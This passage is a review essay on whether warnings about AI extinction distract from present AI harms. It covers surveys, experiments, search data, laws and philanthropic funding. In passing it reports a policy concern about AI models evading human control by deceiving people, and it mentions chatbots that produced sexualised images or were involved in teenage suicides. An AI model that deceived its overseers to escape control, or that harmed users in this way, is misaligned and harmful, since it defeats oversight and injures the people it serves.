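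Price admitted that people have to choose how to spend limited time and money. He thought this was a reason to study the risks together, since separate groups of specialists would use resources inefficiently. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and called the scarcity a "false appearance", arguing that building safe machines would help to solve many of the problems that critics consider more urgent. This may be true of some technical work, but a method for keeping an AI under its owner's control does not protect people whom the owner wants to monitor or fire.

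All these writers described what sensible people ought to do. Editors and legislators could still neglect one danger because they were attending to the other, even if studying both together would be better.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the names of the two sides were part of the trouble. They found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things, each of them a matter of degree:

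| | Usually called near-term | Usually called long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems like today's | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative problems |
| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Harm on a very large scale |

A problem can be near-term in some respects and long-term in others. If courts and employers use biased software for decades, for example, today's technology may make society more unequal in ways that are hard to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected questions like this because neither side regarded them as its own. The gap is real, though they had an interest in pointing it out, since most of their own research was on the longer-term effects of AI systems like those already in use.

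The labels also led people to argue about timing instead of their underlying disagreements. In 2016 Etzioni used a survey to show that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that it was no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

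But better labels would not end every disagreement. A researcher who thinks society should help its worst-off members first has a reason to study discrimination, whenever superintelligence might arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone also noted that problems with extreme effects tend to be speculative, while the best-understood problems tend to be smaller. They suspected this was a central cause of the divide. Prunkl later became one of Swoboda's co-authors.

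### Present harms that might add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves destroy civilisation, which would change the choice between the two concerns. Bostrom and others usually describe a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly does something irreversible. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes permanent collapse.

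Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made it hard to believe anything, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have taken over household devices to attack computer networks. None of this threatens humanity by itself. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and people who no longer trust the news or the authorities begin to riot. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

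One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but most of those economies recovered, and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on an irreversible collapse. Another objection is that so many interacting disruptions would be impossible to track. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build better monitoring and to test the idea in simulations. Nobody has done this yet or estimated how likely the scenario is.

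The argument still matters to the distraction claim because it gives people who fear extinction their own reason to work on surveillance, fraud and job loss. Hinton had not seen those problems that way. Kasirzadeh notes that when Hinton left Google in 2023, he told CNN that his concerns were "different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

Some competition would remain even if Kasirzadeh is right. Preventing a decisive catastrophe calls for central control of the most advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. To address accumulating harms, many separate bodies would each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh wants governments to combine the two systems, but they would have to pay for both, and an official with a limited budget would still have to decide which to build first.

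### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

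Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with the article's opening text. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between the groups that read them.

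Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
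| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still have *p*-values below 0.05 by chance, and the adjusted values account for this.

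The headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of present harms also rose slightly in nearly every comparison, though only the rise in the first study was clearly more than chance. If attention were strictly zero-sum, those ratings should have fallen. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

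In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it would be wrong to dismiss the result. People who believe that extinction warnings distract from present harms might predict such a drop, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

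Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check their earlier results, and the fall did not reappear. The new estimate was +0.11. Its unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about a sixth of a point, so a small fall is possible. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

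Ratings are also a weak test of the claim, because a person can rate every risk as high, while a legislator with limited time has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks, sign a petition for responsible AI development, and say which AI policies they supported. These answers would be closer to what the critics have in mind, but the article reports results only for the ratings.

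The experiments also added extinction headlines to whatever people already knew, whereas the critics fear that an editor will print a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty welfare program. To measure the effect of that substitution, researchers would have to compare the participants who read about extinction with those who read about immediate risks, not with those who read nothing. And by 2024 most participants had probably already seen a year of extinction stories, so five more may have made little difference.

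Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who had made the distraction claim himself, praised the paper when it came out and wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had tested whether individuals were distracted, but not whether the groups that campaign for laws were. He did not think those groups had been distracted either, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

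### What people searched for in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory. Swoboda and colleagues relied on his analysis for much of their case. Grunewald complained that people on both sides confidently asserted their view without checking it. He collected five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each kind weak on its own.

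His search data began in January 2022, so they covered the months before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023. A simple comparison of the two periods would not be enough, because ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore used a statistical model in which general interest in AI could raise both searches about existential risk and searches about present harms. The model then estimated how much interest in existential risk affected each of 14 other topics. Some of his results, in standard deviations, were:

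| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
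| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Grunewald named copyright as the only possible case of distraction, and warned that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, though narrowly. Across all 14 topics, the model estimated two clearly negative effects, two clearly positive ones and ten that could be zero. Searches for copyright and AI ethics still rose a lot over the period, so if interest in extinction reduced them, other factors increased them by more.

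The model works only if nothing outside it affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald acknowledged that this was not true. For example, a lawsuit by authors against an AI company could lead people to search for copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news. He also tried the model on well-known people in AI safety, whom people should search for more when extinction is in the news. It gave the expected result for Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Yudkowsky, but a slightly negative one for Christiano.

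AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction stories as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around then. This may be because reporters who wrote about extinction wanted a critic to quote. If so, the warnings gave these critics a larger audience, though some of that audience will have heard them discuss extinction rather than discrimination or working conditions.

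Grunewald was less sure about environmentalism. Defenders of AI safety sometimes say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from litter or lost habitats. He thought this was mostly because few environmentalists care only about present damage, so few would complain. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, and he could imagine someone arguing that climate change had drawn attention away from it. Deaths from air pollution have fallen as a share of all deaths in richer countries, but he noted that they might have fallen anyway.

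He disclosed that he worked closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, and his data ended only months after the warnings of 2023. He eventually came to think the whole argument was beside the point. People who believe extinction is a real danger think it deserves attention, and people who consider it a fantasy think any attention to it is wasted, so he thought agreement about the danger would end the quarrel. It would end most of it, but two people who both put the danger at 5% could still disagree about whether a summit on extinction makes a law on hiring software less likely.

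### Newsrooms and research communities

Surveys and search data cover what readers think and do, but readers choose from what editors publish. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analysed the AI risks that news outlets in different countries report. Overall, outlets gave prominence to socioeconomic and environmental risks and paid less attention to risks from how people interact with AI systems. The pattern varied between countries and, within the United States, with an outlet's politics.

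Talk of extinction has evidently not driven every other AI risk out of the news. An editor's country and politics also seem to influence which risks get covered, so a critic who blames the warnings for missing stories would have to rule out those influences. But nobody can tell from a count of published articles what newspapers would have printed if nobody had talked about extinction. Researchers could get better evidence by following the same outlets before and after a sudden event, such as the May 2023 statement or Coxon's resignation, and checking whether those that covered it most also cut their reporting on present harms. They would need to follow the outlets for months, because an editor may drop a long investigation without changing what is published that week.

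*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics, although the two fields often study related subjects. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had called the divide a mistake in 2019, but few researchers seem to have followed their advice.

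If the fields hardly work together, neither gets much of the help that Price and others expected from a joint approach. The separation also makes it less likely that AI safety has grown by drawing active researchers away from AI ethics, since people who moved would probably keep some of their old co-authors. But co-authorship patterns cannot show which field a new student would otherwise have chosen, or where a grant would otherwise have gone.

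Some critics now make a narrower claim than those of 2015. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that works mainly on present harms, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence when highly capable models already need urgent governance. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't contradict this, because readers may worry about present harms as much as ever while policymakers spend their time on something else.

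*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, draws the same distinction. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social, economic and environmental harms. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Institutions are in one way easier to study than individuals, because legislatures publish their bills and foundations announce their grants.

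## Where laws and money went

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, in the same week that Crawford and Calo complained in Nature about the attention superintelligence was getting. The report discussed superintelligence but concluded that fears about it should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government would need almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused while "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed", a phrase highlighted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

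MIRI called this "very promising", although it amounted to one recommendation about research. Only one of the four workshops behind the report was about safety and control. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, quoted the conclusion that AI systems must be governable and "open, transparent, and understandable" in its notice *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). According to the World Economic Forum (2016), President Obama told Wired that most people weren't spending much time worrying about the singularity and were worrying about whether a machine would take their job. In December the White House published a second report, on that question.

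The warnings of 2014 and 2015 had evidently not taken over the American government's agenda. The warnings of 2023 reached governments much faster.

### Washington and Bletchley in the autumn of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that covered both kinds of risk. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government and hand over their safety test results. The order's list of dangers included a model that evades human control by deceiving people. Biden also told agencies to act on discrimination by software that screens tenants, decides on welfare benefits or advises courts, and to deal with fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

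Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that month that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She still called the order "quite comprehensive". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the legal basis for both the reporting rule for large models and the instructions on discrimination.

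The British government made a different choice for its AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his order. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk were about misuse of advanced AI (for example, to make biological weapons), unpredictable leaps in ability, and loss of human control. The fourth covered AI's other possible effects on society, including on elections, crime and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or automation, but thought national laws and existing international talks were better places to deal with them.

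More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit was a "missed opportunity" which had shut out the people AI affected most. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, who was in London for the summit, asked whether losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for an old man.

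The Bletchley summit is the best example of an agenda that narrowed, and it stayed narrow after the summit ended. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, with technical staff who could test unreleased models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss to people who worry about bias, because few other public bodies had the skills to examine the newest models for it.

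It is harder to say that fear of extinction caused the loss. The ministers also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which would work on a present harm, AI-made images of child abuse. They may have had the US government in mind, since they made the change three days after Harris's successor, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sunak called the Bletchley summit because he was worried about the most advanced systems. Without that worry, he might have held a summit on discrimination, but he might equally have held none.

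Later hosts widened the programme again. The Paris summit of February 2025 covered jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and this time the complaint came from Amodei, who called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The US Senate had meanwhile spread its attention more evenly. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. Neither side gained much from them. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. His annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), listed the forums among the disappointments of a year with "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023".

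### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the strongest example of a law that covers both concerns. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, as a set of rules about how AI is used. The Act bans some uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour or reading the emotions of workers and pupils. Companies that supply AI for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending, exams and policing, must check their data for bias and let a person oversee the system.

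After ChatGPT's release, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act and kept the existing chapters. Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious accidents. Negotiators were finishing the text in 2023, so if that year's warnings had pushed present harms out of European law, the change should have appeared in this act.

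The later history is less tidy. Experts appointed by the Commission wrote a code of practice explaining how companies could meet the rules on systemic risk. In their early drafts, large-scale discrimination was among the risks that companies had to assess. In the draft of March 2025 they moved it to an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code names four risks that signatories must always consider:

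- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

This comes closer to displacement than anything at Bletchley, because the same people were drafting a single list, and they moved discrimination down it while loss of control stayed. The drafters could answer that the Act already deals with discrimination through its rules on hiring and lending. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, while leaving in force the duties of the largest model-makers, which cover loss of control. It gave practical reasons, mainly that the technical standards were not ready and that companies needed relief from costs, and did not cite extinction.

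Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can act against some present harms under other laws. In January 2026, for example, it used the Digital Services Act to investigate Musk's company X, whose chatbot Grok had been making sexualised pictures of real people.

### California and other states

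In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and could have been sued if it caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Crawford and Calo might have made a similar objection.

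By his office's count, Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous month. They dealt with deceptive election videos, faked sexual images, copies of actors' voices and faces, and the labelling of synthetic pictures. So the legislature spent months arguing about catastrophe but also passed many laws on present harms. However, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems stalled in the state Senate at the end of August, and a federal judge struck down two of the laws on election deepfakes the following year.

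In 2025 Newsom signed a California law on catastrophic risks and another on present harms. SB 53, signed in September, requires the largest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophes, meaning accidents or misuse that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. SB 243, signed two weeks later, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by the operators can sue them. Different senators wrote the two bills. New York also has a law of each kind. Its law on companion chatbots took effect that November, and its governor signed the one on the largest models in December.

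Here are the main measures, sorted by the risks they address:

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Privacy, security, jobs | Research only |
| US executive order, 2023, revoked 2025 | Discrimination, fraud, privacy, jobs | Test results for the largest models |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | One of four round tables on risk | Three of the four |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Banned and high-risk uses | Duties for makers of the largest models |
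| California, 2024 | Deepfakes, performers' likenesses | Bill vetoed |
| California and New York, 2025 | Companion chatbots | Safety plans and incident reports |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Sexual images published without consent | None |

Some measures against present harms failed or stalled. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, and another that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then postponed it to June 2026. In each case opponents argued that the rules were too broad or would cost too much, not that legislators should be dealing with superintelligence.

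The two causes have also had the same opponents. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked both rules on chatbots and rules on catastrophes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His agreement with the AI companies in September 2026 was voluntary, and Gebru objected to it because she wanted existing laws enforced.

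People already harmed can use those laws without waiting for new legislation. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Kentucky sued Character.AI a few months later. Newsom signed SB 243 within a year of Garcia's lawsuit, so legislators could still respond quickly to a well-publicised present harm long after warnings about extinction had become familiar.

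### One fortune, two causes

The first grants for AI safety were small by today's standards. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced $7 million to last three years, or about $2.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave just under $1.2 million of it, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger later described the reasoning of those years as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", the kind of argument Matthews had distrusted.

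The same fortune also pays for malaria nets, so Matthews's fear that AI would take money from the poor can be compared with an actual budget. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its commitments to AI safety, security and training people for the field. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives its total for 2025. Berger also wrote there that giving had grown by over 50%, which puts 2024 at roughly $670 million. Smith reported the forecast for 2026.

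| Year | All giving, millions of dollars | AI safety | AI's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 670 | 168 | 25% | about 500 |
| 2025 | just over 1,000 | 351 | 35% | about 650 |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 2,000 | just over 1,000 | 50% | about 1,000 |

AI's share of the money doubled in two years, while the money for everything else also doubled. The 2025 figure for AI is about 300 times the 2015 grant. According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, about 70% of the money given up to the end of 2022 went to global health and wellbeing, a category that includes farm animals, and 30% went to AI, pandemics and other long-term causes. In 2025 global health and wellbeing received over $400 million (Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026)). AI therefore got about 47% of the combined money for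 AI and global health and wellbeing that year.

### The cut of 2023

The best evidence that concern about AI reduced funding for the poor comes from a year when there was less money to share. Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2020 and $300 million in 2021, and tentatively planned to give $500 million in each of 2022 and 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2021). Then the stock market fell. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million in 2022, and in October 2023 it announced $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year.

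Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, gave three reasons for the cut. Their assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. They had found new programmes in global health and wellbeing, such as cleaner air in South Asia, that seemed to do more good per dollar. They were also reconsidering how to divide money between that area and global catastrophic risks, partly because they had found more good grants to make on those risks. As a result, they planned to spend less on global health and wellbeing than they had expected.

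The cut came from a higher funding threshold. Open Philanthropy values a year of healthy life at $100,000 and funds a programme only if each dollar does enough good by that measure. In July 2022 a dollar had to produce $1,100 to $1,200 of benefit, which means saving a year of healthy life for about $83 to $91. By October 2023 it had to produce slightly over $2,000, or a year of healthy life for about $50, so a programme that could save one for $70 no longer qualified. Many of GiveWell's programmes were near the threshold, because they can absorb a lot of money without becoming much less effective. GiveWell also expected other donors to give $421 million in 2024.

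The cut from $350 million to $100 million removed $250 million a year. At the $5,000 per death prevented that Berger and Oehlsen quoted, that money would have prevented 50,000 deaths a year. The true number was probably much lower, since other donors could pay for the best programmes first and some of the money went to other work on health. Berger and Oehlsen did not say how much of the cut was due to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, and the fall in assets would have forced some cut anyway. But Berger had written earlier that year that the losses made trade-offs "much more direct", and this cut was one of those trade-offs. Kaufman had hoped that AI would draw on money people would otherwise have spent on themselves, but that did not happen with this donor in 2023.

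Outsiders found the shift difficult to measure. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up the public grants of several effective altruist funders and at first reported a "squeeze" on global health to pay for AI. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to give much more than the tally showed. Some of the conclusions were withdrawn. With the added figures, GiveWell's funding looked steady while the total grew. Berger had warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture. By his account, $87 million went to GiveWell's charities in 2024, about half of what went to AI.

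The direction has since reversed. Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell in 2026 and had raised this to $1 billion by the middle of the year, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Not all of that can fall in 2026, because AI and GiveWell would then account for the whole $2 billion forecast. The largest grant in Coefficient Giving's history, made jointly with GiveWell, is $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation.

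### Money for work on present harms

None of this money was meant for research on biased software or for workers replaced by machines. Other donors fund most of that work. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris announced that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, would give it more than $200 million, without setting a timetable. In October 2025 a group of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security.

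Smaller grants also grew after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on the 2023 grants before the extinction statement. The Humanity AI pledge came more than two years after the statement.

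AI safety has nevertheless come to receive far more money. Coefficient Giving's own figure and the rough estimates for other large funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $500 million for 2025, with about 70% coming from Coefficient Giving. Humanity AI's pledge works out at $100 million a year, a fifth as much. For 2026 the bulletin's estimates add up to nearly $1.8 billion, about 18 times the yearly pledge.

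These comparisons leave out much of the spending on present harms, including university and government funding for research on fairness and jobs, and work that unions and civil rights groups pay for from their ordinary budgets. Some money also belongs on both sides. For example, the bulletin's total for 2026 includes its own estimate of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, for what the foundation calls AI resilience. That category covers biological weapons, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people.

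### If nobody had worried about extinction

Growth in laws and money for both causes doesn't show that neither took anything from the other, though defenders of AI safety sometimes argue that it does. Suppose foundations gave $10 million a year to work on biased software before 2023 and $20 million afterwards, while AI safety went from $10 million to $100 million. These totals would be the same whether the fear of extinction had reduced or increased funding for work on biased software. Without that fear, the excitement over ChatGPT might have raised that funding to $40 million, in which case the fear cost the work $20 million. Or foundations might have gone on ignoring AI and given $10 million, in which case the fear brought in $10 million more.

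Work on present harms gets a smaller share of the money than it would if AI safety had no rich supporters, but that share can fall even if its funding doesn't. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have given more to global health or pandemic preparedness, which they already supported. There is little reason to think they would have given the money to the Algorithmic Justice League.

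The distraction claim is easier to test when a single decision-maker with a limited budget had already stated its plans. Open Philanthropy in 2023 fits that description, and its case supports Matthews's version of the claim better than Ng's or Crawford and Calo's. For laws, the nearest equivalent is the European code of practice, where discrimination was removed from one list. The American vetoes and delays are weaker evidence, because opponents of those bills had other reasons to oppose them and no bill about catastrophic risk replaced them.

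Future donations may complicate the question further. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable wealth. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, it would come to about $37 billion annually, and GiveWell and Coefficient Giving are both hiring in the hope of directing some of it. If they succeed, wealth from companies founded partly out of fear of AI will pay for many bed nets against malaria. Berger wrote in March 2026 that nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving had a bigger budget that year, but that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

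## How the expectations of 2015 compare with 2026

If superintelligence had been centuries away in 2015, most of the money that donors have since given to AI safety would have been wasted, regardless of who else might have received it. Ng thought the danger was hundreds of years off, and Atkinson thought a century more likely than a decade. Neither based his estimate on a survey. Two surveys of experts existed by the end of 2016, and people drew opposite conclusions from them, although the experts' answers hardly conflict.

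### What the experts had answered

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and could answer "never". They also divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The years below are medians and the last column is an average.

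| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
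| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The bottom row is the least useful because more than two-fifths of its replies came from people at conferences on general intelligence, who believed the field should pursue it. They gave the highest risk and the earliest dates for a 50% and a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They and the first group had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited researchers are a better guide to the field, but only 29 of them replied. They gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 5% chance that it would do so within two years.

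Oren Etzioni distrusted these results and ran his own survey. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

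In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it worried them. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

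The two surveys seem to conflict because Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence while Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which would come later, and because they allowed different kinds of answer. The median estimate among the most-cited researchers was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. A researcher with that view would put the chance below even for 2041, when Etzioni's 25 years end, and the chance of superintelligence lower still. Asked to tick one box, they would tick "more than 25 years", even if they saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence sooner. Only Müller and Bostrom's form let people record such a chance, which is the figure that matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

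Dafoe and Russell exaggerated slightly when they called the surveys "entirely consistent". A quarter of the fellows said "never" when asked about superintelligence, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, which may explain most of the gap, but some of the fellows were probably more sceptical.

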